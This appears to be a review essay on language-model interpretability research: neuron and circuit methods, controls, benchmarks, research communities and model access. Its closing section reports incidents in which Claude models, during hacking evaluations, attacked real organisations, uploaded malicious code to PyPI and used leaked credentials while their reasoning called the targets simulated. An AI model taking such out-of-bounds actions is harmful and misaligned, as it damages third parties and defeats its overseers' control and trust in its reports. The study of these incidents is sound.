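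- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.
- A judge model used short written descriptions of neurons to decide whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off, in the range where the neuron was highly active.

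A description such as "mentions of Colorado" will pass a comparison with random text even if the neuron responds to western states in general. Passages on related subjects would be a harder test. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model.

A group publishing as inneratom-ai repeated the first experiment on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A 300-token answer from the largest model would involve about 86 million neuron activations. Even if each has a clear label, someone still has to explain how they combine.

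The group also found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in Goodfire's model, not 7.8%, when the count includes a block that runs on every token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. It is unknown whether this also explains Goodfire's results. The group plans to test the 90% figure separately.

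Other research supports a more modest version of Goodfire's claim. Arora and colleagues had already found that neuron circuits could be as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. Measuring activations inside the MLP block instead of at its output made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with the feature circuits.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also to text about the evangelist John. The two subjects have nothing to do with each other, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually required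 changing many neurons, though most of them were related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering, which means changing activations to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction.

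### Convincing results from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods can produce similar false findings. Researchers have obtained plausible attribution scores, accurate probes, readable autoencoder features and even circuits from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

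One remedy is to run the same method on randomised copies of the model. If $T$ is the result for the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the results for $B$ random copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The paper applied this test to three probes:

| What the probe predicted | Model | Result |
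|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer was far better than guessing, but none was reliably better than random copies |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were reliably better than random copies |
| Location of places | Pythia, 160 million parameters | The final layers were reliably better than random copies |

A probe can detect sentiment even in an untrained network with random weights, because the network still processes "superb" differently from "awful", and a review containing "superb" is probably positive. The location probe also did fairly well on the model's input embeddings alone, but trained layers added something that random layers did not.

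These experiments show that accurate probes need a control. They cover only probes on small models, and they don't show that most findings about trained models are wrong. For autoencoders and circuits, the paper relies on earlier studies.

Several explanations can fit the evidence equally well, a deeper problem that random controls don't solve. Suppose a model has two induction heads and either one is enough to produce "Nyx". A circuit containing only the first head and a circuit containing only the second can both be small and faithful, so a researcher who reports just one has made an arbitrary choice. More targeted interventions can help, such as disabling each head separately and then both together. If several circuits still fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

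*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed attempts to study how models represent abstract categories. The researchers began with attention maps, which show how much weight each position gives to the others. Deeper in the network, each position mixed information from many tokens, so a line between two words on the map no longer reliably showed a link between them. The maps also looked linguistically sensible even after the researchers shuffled the token embeddings.

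This is a good reason not to identify an induction head from its attention map alone, but it is a weaker objection to patching, which tests whether the head changes the output.

Their other attempt predicted properties of words, such as "is an animal", from BERT's embeddings. In the paper's table, real properties scored 0.25 on one dataset and shuffled ones 0.10, a large gap, although the text says that shuffled properties scored nearly as well. But the highest possible scores were only 0.27 and 0.13, so both results came fairly close to the maximum. Replacing correct categories with random ones lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23, which suggests that the score is a poor test of whether BERT represents categories.

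The experiment used embeddings from before BERT's first layer, so it provides little evidence about later computation. Neither attempt tested circuits or autoencoders, and BERT is the only model named in the results.

### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had each been testing new methods in their own way. Its four kinds of task are completing a sentence with the right name, adding or subtracting, answering simple multiple-choice questions, and answering school science questions. In the name task, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should complete it with "Mary". The known circuit for this task in GPT-2 small includes induction heads.

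The main score for circuits is the distance from perfect faithfulness, averaged over many circuit sizes, so zero is best. On Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored about 0.74, while the best methods scored 0.01 on the name task, close to zero on arithmetic, 0.11 on easier science questions and 0.18 on harder ones. The methods clearly beat chance, but the circuits they find are less faithful on the more realistic questions. In a small model that the team trained to contain a known circuit, the best method scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect and scoring connections at random gave 0.44.

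The benchmark also tests whether researchers can find a particular concept inside a model. One example is the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The sum 30 + 47 has nothing to carry, so a researcher copies the supposed "carry" activations from that sum into the first one. If they really hold the carried 1, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. These are the best results from any layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

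| Units used | Position of the correct option in a science question | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the concept | 84% | 65% |
| Raw activation numbers | 82% | 58% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 67% | 55% |

Autoencoder features did worse than the raw numbers they were supposed to improve on, except for addition on Gemma 2 2B. There the two were about equal and both beat the trained directions, though none of the three exceeded 44%. The figures for addition may also be low because the models don't add by carrying in the way the hypothesis assumes.

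The results on steering are similar. On the AxBench benchmark, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. The benchmark's autoencoders appear on Neuronpedia, a public library of model features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

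Autoencoders still have one advantage over trained directions, which can find a concept such as the carried 1 only if somebody thought to look for it. An autoencoder can reveal concepts nobody had listed, and researchers can then test them by patching. Neurons offer the same advantage without the extra training, which is why Goodfire's results matter for the future of autoencoders.

### Which explanations hold for large models

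Researchers have applied all these methods to models far larger than GPT-2. The examples below are among the largest published, although companies may have studied larger models without publishing the results.

| Method | Large model |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations, as probes require | A model with a trillion parameters |
| Activation patching | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters |
| Circuits of neurons with published faithfulness tests | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
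| Circuit tracing with a replacement model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished |
| Sparse autoencoders | A model with 671 billion parameters |
| Descriptions of neurons | Kimi K3, trillions of parameters |
| Natural-language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6, size unpublished |

The evidence is often least detailed for the largest models. Goodfire published a post in February 2026 about collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, and its staff told Latent Space that they had steered a model of that size in real time. The autoencoder figure comes from *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a summary by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital of an interview with Goodfire's chief executive. Outsiders can inspect a Goodfire autoencoder for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on Neuronpedia. Cammarata reports that the results for Kimi K3 resemble those for Qwen3-32B, but leaves the details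 to a companion paper.

The best-established findings are narrow. Probes can find information in large models that copies with random weights lack, and interventions can show that particular activations affect an output. For short tasks with a one-token answer, researchers can find small circuits that account for most of a model's preference between two answers, even in models with several billion parameters. Labels for individual features and neurons are less certain, and explanations of long answers remain partial for models of any size.

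For the phone advice, a researcher with access to the model could look for activations that represent damage, replace them with activations from a review of an intact phone, and see whether "avoid" becomes less likely than "buy". The result would be good evidence about what caused the verdict, but the warning about repair costs and the suggestion to wait for the next model would each need their own experiments.

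## The research communities and how they came to be separate

A researcher who trains a probe on a language model might call the work NLP interpretability, mechanistic interpretability or explainable AI. The choice often depends more on the researcher's background and intended readers than on the probe. The communities that use these names share many methods, but for several years some of them rarely read one another's work.

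### Who takes part

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts interpretability research by its aims. Some researchers try to design models to be understandable from the start. Explainable-AI researchers have often asked why a model made a particular decision, and developed tools such as LIME and SHAP to answer that. Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. The table adds the other groups that study language models.

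| Group | Typical question | Where they publish | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP interpretability researchers | What has the model learned about language, and how does it represent it? | ACL conferences, the BlackboxNLP workshop | A finding that survives comparison with proper baselines |
| Mechanistic interpretability researchers | What algorithm is the model running? | Online forums, and increasingly machine-learning conferences | A mechanism that researchers can confirm by changing activations |
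| Explainable-AI researchers in machine learning | Why did the model make this decision? | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, journals | A new method that does better on tests of faithfulness |
| Human-computer interaction researchers | Does the explanation help the person using it? | CHI and similar conferences | A measured benefit in a study with users |
| Company teams | What is going on inside our current models? | Company websites, forums, conferences | An answer that helps the company test or fix a model |
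| Startups | Can customers inspect and control their models? | Company posts, some papers | A tool that works on a customer's model |
| Nonprofits | Can these methods make AI safer? | Forums, conferences, open software | A usable tool or a better way to check a model |

The rows describe tendencies, and many people belong in more than one. Sharkey's co-authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the startup Goodfire, the nonprofit EleutherAI, Harvard and Tel Aviv University, among other places.

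Company teams have a particular reason to care about today's models, because their employers are about to release the next ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that his team at Google DeepMind now bases its work on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and let the team measure progress. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he mentions a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team investigated and found that it was just confused. A company can act on that finding even if nobody has mapped the circuit behind the behaviour.

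Human-computer interaction researchers are harder to find in this literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues found few user studies at machine-learning conferences, but researchers who specialise in such studies often publish elsewhere. The finding is therefore better evidence that user studies and machine-learning research rarely appear together than of how much of either exists. Sharkey and colleagues list how people interact with model internals as an open problem.

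### Before the word "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, call the split between the NLP and mechanistic communities a historical accident. Both cite their own earlier papers as part of the NLP tradition, so they write the history from one side of the split, although they give the other side a good deal of credit.

Interest in the inner workings of language models grew after 2013, when a program called word2vec popularized representing words as lists of numbers. By 2016, NLP researchers were examining what neural networks had learned about grammar. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and dominated the field before transformers. Over the next few years they looked at attention maps, traced sentiment and syntax to individual neurons, and trained probes. Some also changed neurons to test whether those neurons affected the output.

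They ran into problems that later researchers also faced. In 2018 and 2019, for instance, NLP researchers reported that some probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still warned about probes on random networks.

Many of these researchers had trouble finding an audience at first. That changed with BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at ACL conferences. In a talk, Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first workshop to November 2018 and the first conference track for interpretability and analysis to July 2020.

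### A term from computer vision

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for research on image models. The term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021.

At the time, interpretability in machine learning mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output. Researchers were becoming sceptical of these maps, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from them. Machine-learning researchers also paid far more attention to images than to text. At ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers referred to the vision conference CVPR as to any ACL conference.

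Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic and, in 2021, switched from images to language. They compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, a comparison repeated in later definitions of the field. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe see it as a continuation of existing work in NLP. Even so, the discovery of induction heads excited NLP researchers, who had described individual attention heads before but not how two of them worked together.

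### Newcomers on the forums

The language-model work attracted people from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many had come across the argument that advanced AI could threaten human existence and that understanding models might reduce the danger. The training programme MATS, which has paired newcomers with mentors in AI safety since 2021, became a common route into the field. According to MATS, a scholar from its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

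Until mid-2023, most mechanistic researchers shared their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. NLP researchers who didn't read those sites often had no idea how large the mechanistic community had become. Mechanistic researchers saw few NLP researchers on the forums and may have concluded that they weren't interested in the work.

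Nanda described the field on the podcast AXRP (2023), shortly before he joined DeepMind. He called the field's definition "annoyingly fuzzy" and emphasised his goal of working out the algorithms a trained model runs, including the intermediate steps, even if that took great time and effort. His two main reasons were that he found the work fun and that he thought people would soon build systems at or beyond human level whose good behaviour might be hard to tell from deception.

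He also explained why some of his colleagues were reluctant to publish. Insights into how models work could help companies build more powerful ones, and Nanda considered this the most likely way for his own work to do harm. He gave the example of a new architecture whose designers had compared it with induction heads and might have taken inspiration from them. He was fairly relaxed about publishing circuits from small models, but much more worried about work that could improve the most advanced ones.

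Two years later, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) used much the same example to defend the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. His examples of interpretability improving models include new architectures that drew on induction heads. To show that the work is useful, an NLP researcher can cite the kind of result that a safety researcher might hesitate to publish.

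### Four meanings of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use "mechanistic interpretability":

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through causal mechanisms in its internal representations.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
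- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

Work on induction heads fits all four meanings. If an NLP researcher trains a probe on BERT and never intervenes on the model, the study fits only the broad technical and broad cultural meanings. The same study by a MATS scholar would also fit the narrow cultural one. Some specialists in causal methods want a stricter technical definition that requires a complete path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet this definition, because they don't explain how the model recognises a repeated pattern.

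The cultural meanings took over partly because the technical ones didn't separate the two groups. In a popular guide from 2022, Nanda wrote that the mechanistic approach "feels distinct" and cited its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, the paper he credited with the technique, as non-mechanistic, even though it uses patching to edit facts stored in a model. Gradient-based attribution, which is closely related to the saliency methods that Olah had wanted to get away from, has since become a standard tool for finding circuits. In 2024 the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas said that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

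### The charge of reinvention

When mechanistic researchers began to submit papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that these papers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Popular introductions to mechanistic research made such omissions more likely, since their reading lists often began in 2021 or 2022.

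The best-documented case is activation patching, which Nanda attributed to the ROME paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Sparse autoencoders also have precedents in NLP, where researchers had been experimenting with sparse representations of words since at least 2018. The other evidence is thin, because Saphra and Wiegreffe rely heavily on social-media posts by annoyed researchers and don't count how many mechanistic papers, or how many NLP papers, missed relevant work. The charge seems fair for particular papers but unproven for the community as a whole.

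Saphra and Wiegreffe nonetheless credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Students wanted to work on it, charities funded it, and student societies at elite universities discussed it. NLP researchers then started to call their own work mechanistic, and the term's broad cultural meaning spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warn that the funding could end. Most of it depends on people who worry about catastrophic risk, some of whom already doubt that interpretability will help.

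Potts shares that doubt for the near term. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing the model's circuits. Potts advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety", while continuing to invest in safety applications for the long term.

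### What the rest of NLP does with the findings

Critics inside NLP complained instead that interpretability research didn't help anyone build better systems. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *From Insights to Actions*, using citations and a survey. They started with all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, and added every paper that cited them or that they cited, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers. They labeled the original papers by their official conference tracks and trained a classifier to assign tracks to the rest.

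Their category, "interpretability and analysis", includes any paper whose main aim is to understand how NLP systems behave or work, so a study of a model's mistakes could qualify even if it uses no explanation method. The number of such papers at the two conferences grew by 78%, from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the largest increase of any track that had existed since 2020.

These papers were also well cited. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine-translation paper from the same year. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better by this measure. Most of the citations came from outside the subfield, although this was also true of other tracks. Interpretability papers ranked second, behind papers on large language models, in connecting otherwise distant parts of the citation graph.

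A citation may be only a passing mention in the background section, so the team looked more closely at influence. They took the ten most-cited interpretability papers and found 456 papers from other areas that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influenced by them. More than a third of these proposed new methods, for example to reduce bias. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody builds on interpretability findings.

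Mosbach and colleagues got a different result when they started from the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, many of which introduced popular datasets, models or methods. Semantic Scholar labels 22 of these papers as highly influenced by interpretability research. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but isn't driven by them. It's hard to say whether 22 out of 50 is low, since they don't report the same figure for machine translation or any other subfield. Semantic Scholar also can't detect an idea that an author absorbed without citing it.

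The team also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability:

| Survey question | Result |
|---|---|
| Considered the research important | 133 of 138 |
| Got research ideas from it | 91% of those in the subfield, 60% of others |
| Changed their view of what models can do because of it | 77% of those in the subfield, 65% of others |
| Said it didn't affect their work | 9 of 138 |
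| Called it very important for research on bias | 72% |
| Called it very important for research on reasoning | 63% |
| Called it unimportant for engineering large language models | 31% |

Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without interpretability research, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. This may be because they know its weaknesses better. Mosbach and colleagues suggest it may also be because outsiders tend to read only the most successful papers.

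The survey and the citation graph both drew on limited samples. People chose whether to answer the survey, and those who dislike interpretability were probably less likely to do so. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, while only five were full professors and only one was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher. The citation graph started from ACL and EMNLP, so it gave little weight to BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's own publications, where much of the mechanistic literature appeared. The study is best read as a measure of how one community influenced its own field up to 2023. Mosbach and colleagues also use the survey to recommend changes to future research, including more work centred on people.

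### Meetings in 2026

Participation has grown a great deal since then. Introducing his interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic at three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. That forecast is little more than a guess, because it extends a short and unusually steep trend.

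Counts from general academic databases are far lower. *Unboxing the Black Box*, which treats mechanistic interpretability as one small branch of explainable AI, found only 23 publications using that term in the Web of Science for 2024, up from 9 in 2023. It attributes the limited interest to the expertise and effort the work requires. The counts are probably also low because such databases don't index forum posts, where much of the work appeared.

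Andrew Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that more than 600 people attended the community's workshop at NeurIPS in 2025. Its next workshop took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report that they received 247 proposals for ICML workshops, compared with about 150 the year before, and accepted 44.

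The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML kept some of the informality of the forums. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work at any stage, including unpublished drafts and papers under review elsewhere, because the workshop doesn't publish formal proceedings. BlackboxNLP also accepts informal submissions, but it publishes peer-reviewed papers in the ACL's archive as well. BlackboxNLP (2026) scheduled its ninth edition for late October in Budapest, alongside EMNLP.

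Mechanistic methods have also revived interest in explanation at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) classified all 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings. Explainability was a theme of five of the eight papers in 2021, two papers in 2025 and 13 of 41 in 2026. The researchers attribute the recovery to sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering. Explainability's share of the programme was still smaller in 2026 than in 2021, because papers on truthfulness, safety and attacks on models had also become more numerous. One workshop's numbers can vary a lot from year to year, but an increase from two to 13 is probably more than chance.

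### Money and geography

Much of the early money for mechanistic interpretability came from charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that these charities granted millions of dollars. Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability* mentions that one of them, Open Philanthropy, issued a call for proposals in 2021, and that Olah wrote the call's text on interpretability. The article also reports that the topic accounted for 20% of MATS research projects in summer 2023. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review on behalf of another philanthropic funder, Schmidt Sciences.

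Companies now invest much more money. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, a startup that Anthropic backs, for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. During the talks, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

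University researchers often rely on more conventional funding. Mosbach and colleagues, for example, acknowledge support from a German federal ministry, a Chilean national AI centre and a grant from Samsung and the Canadian institute Mila. No funding total is available for either community, so it is unclear how much more the mechanistic side receives.

The evidence on countries is also patchy. The eight organisers of BlackboxNLP 2026 all work at universities or research institutes, three in the United States, two in Israel, and one each in the Netherlands, Croatia and Germany. Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) lists six organisers, from Google DeepMind, Harvard, Northeastern, Imperial College London, Oxford and an organisation called Poseidon Research. None of the universities on either list is in Africa, Latin America, or East or South Asia. Fourteen organisers are a poor sample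 of the hundreds of people who write papers, and Mosbach's team included a researcher in Chile. But committees choose speakers and set topics, and these two represent few of the places where people use language models.

### How far the communities have come together

Several people now work in both communities. Mor Geva, a co-author of the Mosbach study, helped organise the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, as did Kayo Yin, who developed contrastive explanations for language models. Aaron Mueller, who led the benchmark for circuits and concepts, helps organise BlackboxNLP. In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting on the next five years of interpretability. Potts wrote his essay for that meeting.

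NLP and mechanistic researchers are also reading more of the same work. BlackboxNLP (2026) cites LessWrong posts on sparse autoencoders and other tools alongside papers from EMNLP and its own workshop in its materials for a challenge to reproduce earlier results. Five years earlier, few NLP researchers would have looked for research on LessWrong. Mechanistic researchers have also moved towards formal publication. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, published their review in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025.

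Differences in publishing habits have lasted longer. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, by 2024 mechanistic researchers had begun to submit to general machine-learning conferences but still mostly avoided the specialised NLP tracks. One obstacle was ACL's restriction on preprints, which it dropped that year. In 2023, BlackboxNLP had also invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. A growing field can fill two large workshops, so their continued existence doesn't prove that the divide remains. Counts of citations between the two communities would be better evidence, but Mosbach's data ends before most of these changes.

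The split between NLP and mechanistic researchers appears to be closing, in both methods and people. A newer disagreement is among mechanistic researchers themselves. The organisers of the 2026 ICML workshop designed its programme around the debate between ambitious researchers, who still want to reverse-engineer models, and pragmatic ones, who will use whatever method solves a problem with current models. Many NLP researchers could join either side, and a researcher who trains probes for a company may now have more in common with an academic who does the same than with a colleague looking for complete circuits.

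There is less sign of a merger with human-computer interaction. BlackboxNLP says it takes inspiration from fields such as machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience, but doesn't name human-computer interaction. The ICML workshop asked for new methods, tools, applications, evaluations and theory. Researchers could submit a user study under several of those headings, but neither workshop's main description specifically asked for one.

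## Who can examine deployed models

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Claude, only through its owner's service. An Anthropic employee can patch an activation inside Claude, but a university researcher can't, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama and use every method described so far, except those that need the training data. The most widely used chatbots are closed, so outsiders who want to study internal computation usually have to use an open-weight model instead.

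### What each kind of access allows

| Access | Methods it makes possible | Who has it for the leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Planted hints, edited prompts, follow-up questions, counts of repeated answers | Any user |
| Token probabilities | Leave-one-out scores, ContextCite, contrastive attribution | Company staff, and customers in part for some models |
| Summary of the chain of thought | A rough check of the reasoning | Many users of reasoning models |
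| Full chain of thought | Disclosure rates, cutting or editing the reasoning, monitoring | Company staff and some outside assessors |
| Activations | Probes, patching, sparse autoencoders | Company staff, and Goodfire at OpenAI |
| Weights | Gradients, further training | Company staff |
| Training data, together with weights | Influence functions, retraining without certain data | Company staff, and some assessors for selected data |

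Text alone is enough for some causal tests. A researcher could ask the phone question 100 times with the real brand name and 100 times with another. If 70 answers advise against the phone in the first case and 55 in the second, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. But this is slow, since testing each of 100 sentences in a prompt this way would take 10,000 answers.

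With token probabilities, researchers would need far fewer runs. However, most attribution methods need the probability of an answer that the researcher supplies, and a service may return probabilities only for text the model has written. In 2025, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens per step for some models, while Anthropic's returned none.

A summary of the chain of thought can't replace the original in a hint test. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the hint may be missing from the full chain of thought too, or only from the summary. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the full chain of thought from users and cited competitive advantage as one of the reasons.

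Companies describe their training data only in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's sources as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and data it generates internally. Outsiders couldn't use that list to tell whether a particular forum post influenced an answer.

Limited access also affects what researchers accept as an explanation. *BELL* (Ahmed, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of prompting a model to write out its reasoning, partly because these also work on closed models. Its score averages a measure of uncertainty with the explanation's coherence and similarity to a reference answer. A fluent explanation that resembles the reference can score well regardless of how the model reached its answer, so the score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

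### Working on open models instead

Downloading a large model is easier than running it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, enough to fill 25 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university groups have that much hardware available.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models for researchers who can't run them themselves. A researcher uses a software library called NNsight to write an experiment, such as replacing the activation at "Nyx" in one layer and recording the next-token scores. NDIF runs the experiment on an already loaded copy of the model, which many researchers can share, and sends back only the requested numbers.

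NDIF needs a model's weights, so researchers can't use it to study closed models unless the owners cooperate. A company could in principle run a similar service for its own model and give outsiders activations without giving them the weights. The company would still have to consider what a competitor could learn from large numbers of activations.

The developers of Llama and Qwen have released the models' weights but not their training data. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, come with their training data and with versions saved at many points during training. OLMoTrace depends on the data, and Trott's study of how attention heads develop depended on such saved versions. Outsiders can study fully open models most thoroughly, but these have generally been smaller and less capable than the leading chatbots, which makes them among the least similar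 to the models people use.

### Do the findings carry over?

The usual defence of this work is that language models are similar enough for findings to transfer. Most have the same basic design and overlapping training data, and researchers have found induction heads in many of them. Cammarata's report that neurons in Kimi K3 resemble those in Qwen3-32B also supports the argument, although both are open models.

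Some behaviour transfers from open models to closed ones. Andy Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that nonsense strings designed to defeat the safeguards of open models often worked on ChatGPT too, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. This is evidence about behaviour only, because two models can respond to the same string for different internal reasons.

Other evidence suggests caution in applying findings from one model to another. *Architecture, Not Scale* found that attention design affected how concentrated a circuit was, and outsiders often don't know which design a closed model uses. Findings can also become outdated between models from the same company, as when monitorability fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

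testingthewaters proposes a way to make the question more testable. An explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does, and should do so on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones. Suggested inputs include gibberish, attempts to defeat safeguards, system prompts, and randomly generated puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. A finding about Qwen that fails on such inputs would be a poor candidate for transfer to anything else.

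General methods have a better record of transferring between open and closed models than particular results do. Anthropic has used circuit tracing and natural-language autoencoders on Claude, so these methods can at least be run on closed models. Researchers mostly don't know whether a specific circuit or neuron found in an open model has a counterpart in a closed one, because only someone with access to the closed model can check.

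### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model was told to find a secret on a fictional company's machine and that there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

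Anthropic first concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. The evidence was Claude's chain of thought, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation, added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

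In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Investigators wanted to know whether the model had really believed this was a simulation, and whether it would have stopped if it had believed the systems were real.

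| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model recognise a real system? | Show separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own | They judged 79% to come from real systems. In the original run, the reasoning clearly did so after 1% of actions. |
| Did signs of a real system change its actions? | Add such signs just before it committed to the upload, then rerun it | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45%. |
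| Would an unambiguous statement stop it? | Add a line saying the host was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. |
| Did reminders of the rules last? | State which systems were allowed, either immediately before an action or three turns earlier | It stopped 90% of the time after an immediate reminder and 40% after the earlier one. |
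| Did its activations match its words? | Use a natural-language autoencoder on 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated | For 44 of them (19%), the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. |

The reruns are the strongest evidence here because the investigators changed the transcript and measured what happened. They suggest that the model's stated belief had little effect on its actions until the evidence became impossible to dismiss. However, each rerun began partway through a long attack, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already in the text. Another Claude model also had to invent the replies from outside systems.

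Answers to follow-up questions were less consistent. When investigators interrupted the transcript and asked about real-world harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they presented the question as a private note that no operator would read. The wording of a question could also change the answer, which is a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot to explain itself.

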